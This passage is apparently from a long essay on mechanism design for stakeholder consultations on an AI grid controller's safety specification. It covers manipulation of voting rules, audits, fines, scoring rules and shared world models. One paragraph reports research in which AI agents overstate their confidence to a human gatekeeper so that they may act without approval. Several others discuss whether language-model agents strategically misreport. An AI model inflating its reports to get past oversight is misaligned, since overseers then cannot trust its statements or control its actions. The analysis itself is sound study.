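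Labellers whose choices vary can gain influence in a different way, by exaggerating their preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller who scores plan A 0.5 higher than the alternative would honestly choose A about 62 per cent of the time. Always choosing A would give that labeller more influence, and Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that exaggerating further always helps as long as some randomness remains in a person's reported choices. This is hard to call lying, since the labeller is only picking the option they think is better. The organisers could tell everyone to always pick the option they prefer, but would then learn less about how strongly people feel.

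### What honest voting costs in four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied equal-weight random dictatorship to four sets of real choices to see how much welfare is lost in practice under a strategyproof rule. The kidney data come from people deciding which of two patients should receive a transplant. In the Community Alignment data, 2,387 people compared responses from language models. The food rescue data come from 19 stakeholders in a charity, who each made 45 choices about who should receive donated food. The Moral Machine data come from people choosing between two groups of characters in trolley problems. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a decision.

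| Dataset | Loss compared with the best total | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food rescue | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The rule falls further short of the best possible result when people disagree more. In food rescue, the case most like a consultation on a safety specification, it achieved 69 per cent of the best possible improvement over coin tosses.

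These losses are much smaller than the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that random dictatorship can lose almost all of the available benefit. This is compatible with the guaranteed share of 1/k because the guarantee concerns total value, whereas their result concerns improvement over a coin toss. Suppose one outcome of a decision is worth 10 to the trust, and the other is worth 4 each to the association and the operator. The totals are 10 and 8, and random dictatorship achieves 8.67 on average, or 87 per cent of the best. A coin toss would achieve 9, so relative to that, the best outcome gains 1 and random dictatorship loses 0.33.

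The table also doesn't show whether strategyproofness is worthwhile, because none of the calculations includes lying. They measure the loss from using the rule when people are honest, but not the benefit when people would otherwise lie. The underlying weights are uncertain too. On choices held back for testing, weighted sums of features predicted 88 per cent of answers about kidneys but only 60 per cent in the Moral Machine data. In the kidney data, people who saw an identical question again gave a different answer 6.9 per cent of the time, so inconsistent answers are not necessarily dishonest.

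In the Community Alignment data, both random dictatorship and maximising total benefit left some people worse off than coin tosses would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore propose floors, which guarantee every participant some minimum benefit. Floors are closer to a safety specification, but they bring back the incentive to invent a red line. Suppose an operator gains 3 from one decision and loses 1 from another, and everyone else wants both. Its net gain is 2, so a floor of zero has no effect. If it pretends not to care about the first decision, it appears to have a net loss of 1, and the system has to give way on the second decision to meet the floor.

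### What the two approaches assume

| | Kleine Buening and colleagues | Wojtowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people submit | Noisy choices between pairs | Their exact weights |
| What the system can do | Set each feature independently | Choose one of two options, many times |
| Is honesty optimal? | Nearly, given enough comparisons | Exactly, under the voting rules |
| Welfare if people are honest | Close to the best with many labellers and evenly spread opinions | No guarantee, and losses of 16 to 42 per cent in four datasets |

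Both approaches need a fixed list of features that captures everything people care about. If the list omits the length of the longest power cut, a trust whose generators run for 8 hours cannot express its main concern honestly, and may distort its other answers to compensate. The list also determines which lies are possible. In the five-labeller example, deleting the feature that nobody cared about would have ruled out the lie described there, but the fifth labeller could still have won by claiming a strong dislike of the first feature.

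Voting on decisions fits the grid better than the box does, because each vote concerns two options that the controller actually has. But it assumes that the value of one decision does not depend on the others, and a district that lost power yesterday may care much more about losing it again today. The designers also need to know which decisions will arise, and those most important for safety may be rare emergencies that nobody thought to describe.

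### Honesty when a model keeps retraining

AI systems increasingly learn from data that earlier systems produced and people then selected. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) modelled this process with two participants, the owner of an AI system and the public. They proved that, in their model, neither can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the other reports. The owner filters the system's outputs and trains the next version on those that survive. The public then decides which of the new outputs to keep and share, these join the pool of data, and the cycle repeats. Both participants select by a version of the Bradley–Terry model.

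The theorem covers only the outputs that survive in the limit of infinitely many rounds, and it assumes that both sides' preferences are fixed. If the two sides share any favourite outputs, only those survive. If they share none, only the owner's favourites survive, and the public's preferences affect only which of them do. The owner therefore always gets one of its favourites, which makes it a dictator in the sense of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Neither side can gain by lying.

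Falahati and colleagues tested the process with GPT-2, a small language model, and with artificial data. They checked where the process settled but did not test whether anyone could profit from a false report. If the network operator filtered the plans that a grid controller learned from, and households rated only the remaining plans, they could answer honestly for years without moving the controller beyond the plans the operator liked best.

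## Which reports can be verified, and what verification achieves

The organisers of the grid consultation could check much of a stakeholder's type, although voting rules, payments and training methods all assume that nobody else can observe it. In *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, Erlanson and Kleiner (2019) distinguish private preferences from private information based on hard facts, which an outsider can learn at a cost. For example, the European Commission may read merging companies' internal documents before it accepts that their merger will save money.

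### What evidence can settle

The stakeholders in the grid consultation might make these claims:

| Claim | Possible evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 300 patients depend on mains power at home | Prescriptions and equipment records | How much the trust minds a risk to them |
| A set of batteries would cost £8 million | Tenders and invoices | The cost of safeguards that nobody has built yet |
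| Without an agreement, the operator would keep its present software | The supplier's contract | Whether the operator would put up with unsupported software |
| The trust cannot accept more than 2 hours | None that is conclusive | Whether it would tolerate 6 |

Past spending is weak evidence of how much a trust minds power cuts. A trust that has never bought spare fuel may mind them less than it says, or it may not have had the money.

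Even a factual claim can be hard to test if a stakeholder wants to look weak. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, assume that anyone can fail a test on purpose without the examiner knowing. They cite Myerson's example of piano playing, where only a good pianist can play well but anyone can play badly. If the hospital trust's own staff test its generators, they could leave the tank half empty, so a failure after 2 hours wouldn't prove that the generators can't run for 8, though an 8-hour run would prove that they can. The organisers would need an engineer who controls the fuel, or logs from before anyone had a reason to lie.

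### When the right outcome requires a lie

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, modeled evidence as a limit on lying, so that the reports a party can get away with depend on its true type. They showed that if the model meets the nested range condition, the revelation principle still holds, and a designer needs to consider only rules that reward honesty. The condition requires that whenever type A can pass as type B, and B can pass as C, A can also pass as C.

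Some evidence meets this condition. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) considers evidence that people can hide but not fabricate. For example, a hospital with records of 200 patients could claim any number up to 200, including every number that a hospital with 100 could claim.

Inspections with a margin of error may not meet this condition. Suppose hospitals apply for a protected power line, and each has 100, 200 or 300 patients who depend on electricity at home. The organisers want to protect the hospitals with 200 or 300 such patients. Their inspectors notice if a hospital overstates its number by 200, but not by 100.

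If the organisers accept claims of 200, a hospital with 100 patients will claim 200 and get a line. If they accept only claims of 300, a hospital with 200 patients can get a line by claiming 300, but the inspectors would catch one with 100 that tried. This second rule protects exactly the right hospitals, but only if those with 200 patients lie. No rule that rewards honest reports can do the same, because organisers who accept an honest claim of 200 must also accept a false one. The second rule also denies a line to any hospital with 200 patients that reports honestly, and an engineer who copied the accepted figures into the world model would overestimate the number of patients.

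The example follows one in Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer's *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021). They also showed that when the revelation principle fails, finding the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This is true even if there are only two outcomes and everyone wants the same one.

Ball and Kattwinkel recover the revelation principle by letting the designer choose the test separately from the claim. For example, a hospital that honestly reports 200 patients could be given the inspection designed for claims of 300. It would pass, whereas a hospital with 100 patients would fail. The designer therefore has to decide which test each claim should trigger, as well as which claims to accept.

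### Whom to check

Checking every claim would be expensive. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a contract in which one party's income varies and the other can observe it only through a paid audit. If the contract fixes in advance which reports trigger an audit, the best arrangement is a constant payment, with an audit only when the first party reports an income too low to pay it. This resembles ordinary debt, where outsiders examine the accounts only in a bankruptcy. Organisers of a consultation could similarly apply a standard requirement to everyone and investigate only those who ask for an exception. Townsend also found that random audits can do better than a fixed rule.

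When several parties compete for one benefit, the organisers also have to choose whose claim to check. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) showed that the best rule for a case without payments names a favoured party and a threshold. Suppose three hospitals want one mobile generator, each check costs 1, hospital A is the favoured party and the threshold is 5. If B and C claim that the generator is worth 4 and 5 to them, their claims minus the cost of a check are 3 and 4, both below the threshold, so A gets the generator and nobody is checked. If B claims 8 and A claims 6, the organisers check B and give it the generator if the claim is true.

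B and C can win only if the organisers check their claims, so exaggerating doesn't help them. A, the favoured party, can win without being checked, but only when the others' claims are low, which A cannot influence. Other things being equal, the favoured party is more likely to be one that is expensive to check. Ben-Porath and colleagues take the costs of checking as given, but in a real consultation such a rule might encourage stakeholders to keep poor records so that their claims are more expensive to check.

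A clause in a specification affects everyone, so Erlanson and Kleiner's setting is closer to the grid. The organisers choose between a new policy and the status quo. Each party may either vote, which gives it a standard weight, or make a specific claim for more influence. The organisers subtract the cost of a check from each claim, then add up the votes and the reduced claims. They check a claim only if it is decisive, meaning that the result would have been different if the claim had been just strong enough to earn the standard weight.

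Suppose checks are free and a simple vote counts as 1. According to each party's records, a proposed clause is worth −5 to the operator and 2 each to the trust and the households' association. With honest claims, the total is −1 and the clause fails. If the trust claims 6, the total becomes 3 and the clause would pass. But the trust's claim is decisive, so the organisers check it, discover the lie and reject the clause. The trust ends up no better or worse off than if it had been honest.

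This rule has the same weakness as VCG payments, which is that allies can get what they want by lying together. If the trust and the association both claim 6, the total is 7. Replacing either claim with 1 would still leave a total of 2, so neither claim is decisive, the organisers check nobody, and the two allies get the clause. Randomly checking some claims that aren't decisive would make this riskier.

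Checks can also miss lies. Suppose a check detects a lie with probability p, and the only penalty is losing the decision. Erlanson and Kleiner show that a party making the strongest claim may then be at most 1/(1 − p) times as likely to get its way as a party with the weakest case. Otherwise, someone with a weak case would make the strongest claim and hope to escape detection. For example, if p is 0.2 and a simple vote for the clause succeeds 40 per cent of the time, no claim may succeed more than 50 per cent of the time. The organisers must also check some claims that are not decisive, because a liar whose decisive claim fails a check is no worse off than if they had been honest.

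All these rules require the organisers to keep paying for checks that will never find a liar if the rules work, so a finance department might well consider the spending wasteful.

### How large a fine has to be

Fines allow the organisers to check less often. Suppose a lie would gain a stakeholder g, and the organisers catch it with probability p. A caught liar loses the gain and pays a fine f. Compared with honesty, the lie brings g with probability 1 − p and costs f with probability p, so honesty is best when

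p·f ≥ (1 − p)·g.

If g is £3 million and the probability of detection, p, is 0.2, then 0.2f must be at least £2.4 million, so the fine f must be at least £12 million. The required fine rises quickly as detection becomes less likely.

| Chance of catching the lie | Smallest fine for a gain of £3 million |
|---|---|
| 50% | £3 million |
| 20% | £12 million |
| 5% | £57 million |
| 1% | £297 million |

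Here p is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that an audit detects the lie. Auditing 40 per cent of claims with a test that misses half of all lies gives a p of 0.2. If the liar keeps the gain when caught, the condition becomes p·f ≥ g, and the fine in the example rises to £15 million.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar condition, in which a liar's expected payoff is the benefit minus the chance of an audit times the penalty. The paper mentions two real penalties. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. Under this condition, an exporter who gained the whole turnover would be deterred by an audit chance of at least 20 per cent with the lowest fine, or 10 per cent with the highest. Virginia makes drivers who evade a toll pay the toll and a fee of up to $100, so with the maximum fee, a chance of about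 5 per cent would be enough to deter evasion of a $5 toll.

Das and colleagues assume that when people are indifferent between honesty and lying, they do whatever is worst for the auditor. A fine of exactly £12 million leaves the trust indifferent, so a cautious organiser would set it slightly higher. The organisers should also audit more often when a false claim would gain more. With a fixed fine of £12 million, a claim worth £3 million needs a 20 per cent chance of detection, but one worth £1 million needs only about 8 per cent.

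### When fines fail

Auditors sometimes accuse honest people. Suppose an honest trust has a probability q of paying the fine by mistake. Honesty then has an expected cost of q·f, and the condition becomes

(p − q)·f ≥ (1 − p)·g.

If q is 0.05, the required fine rises from £12 million to £16 million, and an honest trust can expect to lose £0.8 million. If q is as high as p, no fine is large enough. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2011), in *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, describe a related result by Ivan Png that in a standard model of crime, where offenders keep their gains, wrongful convictions weaken deterrence as much as wrongful acquittals. They add that punishment is costly, so courts should set a higher standard of proof than the one that deters the most crime. The same reasoning favours a high standard of proof for audits, especially if an auditor can show that a figure is false but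 not that the trust knew it was.

The stakeholder must also be able to pay the fine. If the households' association has only £2 million and would gain £3 million from a lie, the organisers must catch the lie at least 60 per cent of the time to deter it. The trust might be able to pay £12 million, but its patients would suffer.

Taking back a benefit after a lie is discovered may not be enough to deter lying. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2016), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-Post Verification and Limited Penalties*, studied prizes such as grants, where the organisers eventually learn the truth but can take back only part of the winner's benefit. If the highest claim wins, everyone makes the highest possible claim, and the result is no better than a random draw. The best rule ignores some differences between claims. With few applicants, it limits how high or low a claim may go. With many, it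 shortlists everyone above a single threshold, sometimes adds weaker applicants, and picks the winner from the shortlist at random. Giving weaker applicants some chance of winning makes lying less attractive to them.

According to *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025), effective audits usually require either extensive knowledge of the participants or the power to punish them heavily. Organisers of a first safety consultation could easily lack both.

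The organisers can't sensibly fine a stakeholder for the requirement it reports, because no audit could prove that the trust would have tolerated 6 hours. They could fine the trust for giving false evidence about its generators, but if they instead removed hospitals' protection from power cuts, the penalty would fall on patients.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

Some reports cannot be checked when they are made but can be checked later. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happens. Under a strictly proper rule, only an honest forecast maximizes the forecaster's expected payment. One such rule, based on the Brier score, pays 1 − (r − ω)² for a forecast r, where ω is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Another common rule uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018)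 notes that among forecasters who start from the same beliefs, those with more information can expect higher scores.

Suppose the operator believes that there is a 30 per cent chance of a fuel shortage next winter, and the organisers will pay it £10 million times its Brier payment. An honest forecast earns £7.9 million on average:

10 × [0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) + 0.7 × (1 − 0.3²)] = 7.9.

A forecast of 50 per cent would earn only £7.5 million. But if the organisers intend to loosen the cap whenever the forecast is at least 50 per cent, and a looser cap is worth £3 million to the operator, the false forecast leaves it £2.6 million better off than an honest one. The organisers would have to raise the £10 million to at least £75 million to remove the operator's incentive to misreport.

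Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, illustrates this conflict with a weather forecaster whose relative owns a banquet hall. The forecaster has a reason to predict rain so that the mayor will move a ceremony indoors. Boutilier proposes compensating the forecaster for the decision as well as paying for accuracy. In the grid example, the organisers could pay the operator £3 million whenever they keep the strict cap. The operator would then have no stake in the decision, and the scoring rule would work again.

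This requires the organisers to know the stake, which the operator can also misstate. If the looser cap is really worth £3.5 million and compensation is £3 million, the operator gains £0.5 million by lying and loses only £0.4 million in the score. Boutilier shows that if organisers can limit their uncertainty about the stake, they can also limit how much a forecaster gains by lying and how far the forecast strays from the truth.

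A gradual decision rule does not remove the problem. Suppose the chance of a looser cap equals the operator's forecast r, while its true belief is b. The operator then chooses r to maximise

−10(r − b)² + 3r,

which gives r = b + 3/20. It therefore overstates the risk by 15 percentage points. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, derived this formula for AI agents that report their confidence before a human or another system decides whether to let them act. They also found that detecting an exaggeration of size Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² observations. For the operator's 15 points, this is about 44 winters. An experiment with language models in 540 configurations confirmed their predictions. The result matters for a gatekeeper that relies on an AI controller's own statement of how safe an action is, if the controller's training rewards it for acting without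 approval.

Some forecasts about the decision itself will never be tested. The operator might predict that a 4-hour cap would cause a fuel shortage and a 10-hour cap would not. If the organisers believe this and choose 10 hours, nobody learns what would have happened under 4. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that an ordinary proper scoring rule then no longer ensures honest forecasts. Lovén and colleagues describe a known fix, which is to give every option some chance of being adopted and adjust the scores for those chances. If the 4-hour cap had a 1 per cent chance, a score based on its outcome would be multiplied by 100. Organisers would sometimes have to adopt a cap they thought was worse. The fix also doesn't work if forecasters have their own stake in the decision.

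### Comparing reports with one another

When no outcome will settle a question, organisers can compare people's answers. In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, organisers pay each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's.

Suppose two engineers separately inspect an old substation. An engineer who finds a fault thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other will too, and one who finds none thinks the chance is 30 per cent. The organisers know these numbers, so they treat a report of a fault as an 80 per cent forecast that the other engineer will report one, and a report of no fault as a 30 per cent forecast. They then score the forecast against the other engineer's report. If the other engineer is honest, an engineer who finds a fault expects a Brier payment of 0.84 for reporting it and 0.59 for reporting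 no fault.

The engineers could each earn even more, 0.96, without an inspection by agreeing always to report a fault. An engineer with a stake in the decision could also profit from lying. If denying a fault would save the engineer's employer £3 million, and the engineer shares this interest, the organisers would have to multiply the payments by at least £12 million, because the lie lowers the expected score by only 0.25.

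Organisers don't need to know such numbers to use the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They score points for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Suppose 40 per cent of households say they could not cope with a 4-hour power cut, but the average prediction was 25 per cent. (Prelec uses a geometric average.) That answer scores ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. The opposite answer scores ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22.

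The method relies on people treating their own view as evidence about others' views. A household that could not cope will usually give a higher estimate than its neighbours of how many households could not cope, so it expects its answer to be surprisingly common. If everyone starts with the same beliefs and reasons this way, and the sample is large enough, answering honestly is best for each person as long as the others do so too.

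An organised campaign could exploit this reward. If the association persuaded thousands of members to say that they could not cope, and other households did not foresee it, the false answer would become surprisingly common and the members who gave it would receive a bonus. There is also no large sample of network operators. The trust has peers, but other hospitals share its interest in a strict cap, so their agreement would be weak evidence of honesty.

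### What a proof certificate adds

Stakeholders often defend a requirement by describing its consequences, and a verifier can test some of these claims. For example, the operator might say that no controller could meet a 1-hour cap with the present power stations. If the verifier produces a certificate for a controller that meets the cap, the claim is false relative to the world model. The organisers can check the certificate with little computation and almost no risk of error, so p is close to 1 and they need only a very small fine. If the verifier finds no such controller, the operator may be right, or the search may have missed one.

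The trust might also say that a power cut of more than 2 hours would shut its operating theatres. A certificate could confirm that this follows from the world model, but not that the trust gave the right figure for its generators. Comparing that figure with other data in the model may expose an error. Even if the figure is right, the certificate shows only how a longer cut would affect the theatres, not whether the trust would accept one in return for cheaper electricity.

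## Whether a shared world model helps the manipulator or the auditor

A shared world model helps the organisers check what stakeholders tell them, but it can also help stakeholders work out what to say. ARIA planned an interface for auditing and editing scientific models and reviewing sample trajectories (simulated runs of the system). On the grid, the hospital trust could enter a 4-hour cap and see how often the resulting controller would cut off each hospital. If the organisers connected the model to the rule that combines the reports, the trust could also enter a false ranking and see which controller it would get.

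Under a strategyproof rule such as the median, a shared world model gives nobody a new reason to lie, because no stakeholder can gain by misreporting even if it can predict the others' reports. The danger arises under rules that rely on stakeholders not knowing what the others will report, such as the points system and mechanisms that are only Bayesian incentive compatible.

### Learning what the others want

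*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) lists three things that can make manipulation difficult: computing the manipulation may take too long, the voter may know too little about the other voters, or the rule may involve chance. A shared world model mainly supplies information, so it mostly affects the second.

Under the points system, a trust that valued the 4-hour cap at 0.6 gained by submitting 1, 10, 4 only if it was more than 60 per cent sure that the households' association ranked 1 hour second. Suppose it is only 50 per cent sure, but the model covers household bills and the harm power cuts do in homes. It could then calculate that most households would be better off with a 1-hour cap than a 10-hour one. If this makes the trust 90 per cent sure, the lie becomes worthwhile, even though nobody has leaked the association's ranking.

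A manipulator can succeed with only partial information about others' preferences. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 options. Each network was given its own preferences and one type of summary of all voters' preferences, such as which option in each pair a majority preferred. Under two of the three methods of generating preferences, large enough networks given these pairwise majorities learned to gain from strategic voting under all eight voting rules tested. They gained most under rules such as Borda's points system.

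Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, was much harder for these networks to exploit, but a voter who knew every ballot could gain quite a lot by exploiting it. Rules like this may therefore lose the most protection when a shared model makes the other ballots easy to predict, although Holliday and colleagues did not test such a model. Two rules based on pairwise majorities, Minimax and Split Cycle, were the least manipulable overall.

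### Searching for a lie that works

Even a well-informed stakeholder has to find a lie that benefits them. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) hoped that a well-chosen voting rule could make finding one impractically slow.

They first showed that many common rules offer no such protection. Under these rules, a voter can put the option they want to win at the top, then fill each lower place with any option that can go there without beating it. If no option fits, the voter's chosen option cannot win. In the grid example, the trust puts 1 hour first, which brings that cap to three points. Putting 4 hours second would give the 4-hour cap four points and the win. Putting 10 hours second gives the 10-hour cap only three points, and it loses the tie-break. The 4-hour cap goes last, also with three points, which makes the ranking 1, 10,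 4. With 31 caps there are about 8 × 10³³ rankings, but this method needs fewer than 1,000 score calculations.

Bartholdi and colleagues then found a voting rule for which the method fails. The Copeland rule scores each option by the number of pairwise contests it wins minus the number it loses. A second-order version breaks ties by adding up the scores of the options that each tied option has beaten. Chess federations use this tie-break or something close to it. Under this version, moving a favourite up the ballot can help its rivals by changing the scores of options they have beaten, so a voter cannot rely on building a ballot one place at a time. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a lie that helps the voter under this rule is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

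They acknowledged that this protection concerns the worst case and that good shortcuts might work in most other cases. If there are only a few options, a voter can try every ballot. The trust can rank three caps in only six ways, and a rule that asks for an ideal cap as a whole number of hours from 0 to 30 allows only 31 reports.

Later research found many such shortcuts. According to *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017), Toby Walsh showed experimentally that the single transferable vote is easy to manipulate, although the problem is NP-complete even for one voter. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) makes the same point about many real-life sets of preferences. The earlier *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) cautions that a shortcut that usually gives the right answer does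 not prove that the problem is easy on average.

### How rare are profitable lies?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that a profitable lie exists somewhere, not that such cases are common enough to matter in practice. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) shows that, with three options and all rankings equally likely, a randomly chosen voter who submits a random ballot instead of a truthful one has a non-negligible chance of gaining by it, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to a choice between two options.

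Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved a similar result for four or more options, but only for rules that treat all options alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that restriction. Let ε be the smallest share of ranking combinations whose outcome a designer would have to change to make the rule strategyproof. With n voters and k options, the share of combinations in which somebody can gain by lying is at least

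ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶).

For three stakeholders and three caps, the formula guarantees a share of less than 10⁻¹⁵⁰, which is useless as an estimate, since the trust alone can gain in 4 of the 36 combinations that the other two might submit. Mossel and Rácz did not try to make the formula precise. It matters because the guaranteed share falls only as a power of n and k, while the number of possible ballots grows much faster. In the cases the formula counts, a voter can gain by rearranging only four neighbouring options, so with 31 caps there are at most 644 false ballots to try.

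Friedgut and colleagues conclude that a voter who can test ballots on a voting rule and see the results can find a manipulation efficiently, at least if the rule treats all options alike. A shared model open to queries would let every stakeholder run such tests. Friedgut and colleagues also say that computational difficulty may still offer some protection, because real preferences are not uniformly random and perhaps only a few voters can find a profitable lie.

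### What AI agents add

These searches used to require an expert who understood the voting rule. An AI agent that can write code could now program one for a small consultation, and other stakeholders could reuse the program. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents already have access to everyone's opinions and rank proposals for absent users, so searching for better rankings would add little to an agent's work.

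There is much less evidence on whether AI agents would do this without being told to. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 600 small elections, in half of which a voter could gain by lying. A program finds the best ballot by trying every one, which takes at most 120 attempts. The paper reports no results for language models, and Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues found no peer-reviewed study that had measured their performance on this exact task. They calculated that, where a voter could gain by lying, a random ballot would succeed 13 per cent of the time under the points system and 30 per cent under instant-runoff voting. Holliday and colleagues' poorly informed networks, by contrast, had more trouble exploiting instant-runoff voting than the points system, so a designer can't judge how well a rule resists manipulation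 by testing it against one kind of opponent.

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested language models in simulated markets for jobs, high schools and nursery places. Five agents competed for five places, and every agent knew everyone's preferences, because the researchers wanted the conditions most favourable to strategic lying. The agents were still much more truthful than people in comparable experiments with deferred acceptance, and more truthful than people under a variant that sometimes rewards lying.

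Full information, then, did not make these agents lie habitually, but they may not have looked for profitable lies. One of the two models, GPT-5.2, ran with its reasoning setting switched off, and stronger models have since appeared. An operator's agent would also have instructions to get the operator a good cap. In Pais and Pintér's school-choice experiment, by contrast, human participants were more truthful when they knew less about the others.

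### What an auditor can check

An auditor can also use the model, first to check whether a stakeholder's answers are consistent. The trust might say it could never accept a 6-hour power cut, then accept one in another answer in return for 12 hours' warning. It might also rank the caps in an order that makes little sense for a hospital.

Nobody with single-peaked preferences could hold the trust's false ranking, 1, 10, 4, so an auditor could flag it without knowing anything about the trust. The trust's only single-peaked lies are 4, 1, 10; 4, 10, 1; and 10, 4, 1. The 4-hour cap wins with any of them, just as it does with the truth, so none of them helps the trust.

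This check protects against lying in three of the four combinations in which the trust can gain by it, so the points system is still not strategyproof. In the fourth, the association and the network operator both rank the caps 10, 4, 1, and the trust gains by reporting 4, 1, 10. The check does not prevent this lie because the reported ranking is single-peaked.

The check can also flag an honest stakeholder, such as a hospital that needs the same generators under either of the looser caps and so prefers the one with cheaper electricity. The auditor could use the world model to help test that explanation. If the model shows that a 4-hour cap would require fewer generators and that the saving on electricity would be tiny, the auditor has reason to ask the hospital to justify its preference.

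Economists have a more general check, called a revealed-preference test. Suppose the trust has 12 credits to spend on hours of backup power and hours of warning before a cut. The organisers ask what it would buy at two sets of prices.

| Price of backup power | Price of warning | What the trust buys | Cost of its other choice at these prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 credits an hour | 1 credit an hour | 5 hours of power, 2 of warning | 9 credits |
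| 1 credit an hour | 2 credits an hour | 2 hours of power, 5 of warning | 9 credits |

At the first prices, the trust could have bought its second choice and had 3 credits left over, so it apparently prefers 5 hours of power and 2 of warning. At the second prices, the same reasoning implies the opposite preference. If more of each is better for the trust, no fixed preferences can explain both answers.

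Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a list of such choices passes the full version of this test exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains them all. The test therefore catches careless liars and people who answer at random, but also honest people who make mistakes. A stakeholder who invents one set of preferences and sticks to it will always pass, and an AI agent that works out each answer should make this easy.

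### A lie that no consistency test can catch

The strength of a preference is especially hard to check. Suppose the organisers choose the cap c that minimises

w₁|c − 1| + w₂|c − 4| + w₃|c − 10|,

where the weights are how much the trust, the association and the operator say they mind each hour of distance from their ideals. If all three true weights are 1, honest reports give a cap of 4 hours, but the trust can lower it to 1 by claiming a weight of 10.

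No consistency test can refute this claim. A hospital with a weight of 10 could exist, and the trust can answer every further question as that hospital would. Its answers will fit single-peaked preferences and pass the revealed-preference test. The same is true whenever a stakeholder imitates another possible type of stakeholder. Consistency tests can narrow the types a stakeholder can claim to be, but they cannot show which of the remaining types it is.

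The trust also doesn't need such an extreme number. Any weight above 2 moves the cap to 1 hour, because the trust then outweighs the other two combined. If the auditor uses the world model to work out how many patients an extra hour would harm, and concludes that any weight between 1 and 3 is plausible, the trust can claim 2.5 and still get the 1-hour cap it wants.

The organisers could calculate the weights from the model instead of asking for them, perhaps in proportion to the number of people whom an extra hour would seriously harm. The trust would then have no weight to exaggerate. But somebody would have to choose the formula, and the trust would have a new reason to argue about the number of patients in the model.

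### Fighting over the model

Stakeholders who cannot gain by misstating their ideals may still gain by changing the model. Suppose the median rule has set the cap at an average of 4 hours without power a year, and a severe storm would add 20 hours. If the modelled chance of such a storm is 3 per cent a year, storms account for 0.6 of the 4 hours, and the controller may allow 3.4 hours of other power cuts. The table shows what happens if one party gets the modelled chance changed while the true chance remains 3 per cent.

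| Storm risk in the model | Other power cuts allowed | Certified limit | True limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (accurate) | 3.4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 10% (the trust's figure) | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Storms left out (the operator's choice) | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4.6 hours |

The trust's ideal is 1 hour, so it gains by exaggerating the risk. The operator's ideal is 10 hours, so it gains if the modellers forget about storms. The verifier's proof is sound in all three cases. The median rule doesn't prevent either lie because it only governs the choice of the cap.

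Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate them. This helps counter the operator's omission, but it also favours anyone who submits a high estimate of harm. If the modellers always adopt the most cautious figure they are given, the trust can tighten the limit without anyone else's support.

Omissions may be harder to spot than exaggerations, because an auditor can ask for evidence for a figure of 10 per cent but has nothing to question when storms are left out. ARIA warns in a footnote to its programme thesis that even a fully transparent model applied to something like crime can have bias hidden in its structure and free parameters. A grid model raises similar problems wherever engineers have to use judgement.

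ARIA's planned interface would monitor whether incoming data fit the model, but enough evidence can take too long to arrive. A decade without a severe storm has a 74 per cent chance if the yearly risk is 3 per cent, and a 35 per cent chance if it is 10 per cent. Ten quiet years would therefore be only modest evidence for the lower figure.

Open access gives opponents a better chance of exposing such tactics. The association could query the model and find that each extra percentage point of storm risk uses 0.2 hours of the cap. It would then know which number to challenge, and the organisers could spend their audit budget on the few figures that matter most. ARIA also planned a version control system for models, which could let auditors see when a disputed number changed.

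Sharing one model across several decisions might also discourage exaggeration. If the same estimate of storm risk determines how much fuel hospitals must store, a trust that exaggerates the risk will have to pay for larger tanks. This would work only if the cost of the fuel exceeded the benefit of a tighter limit, and if the organisers refused requests to use a separate estimate for each decision.

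### Who may query the model, and when

There may be no direct experiment that compares how people report with and without a shared world model. The case for one access rule over another therefore rests on the theory above and on experiments in other settings. The main choices are these:

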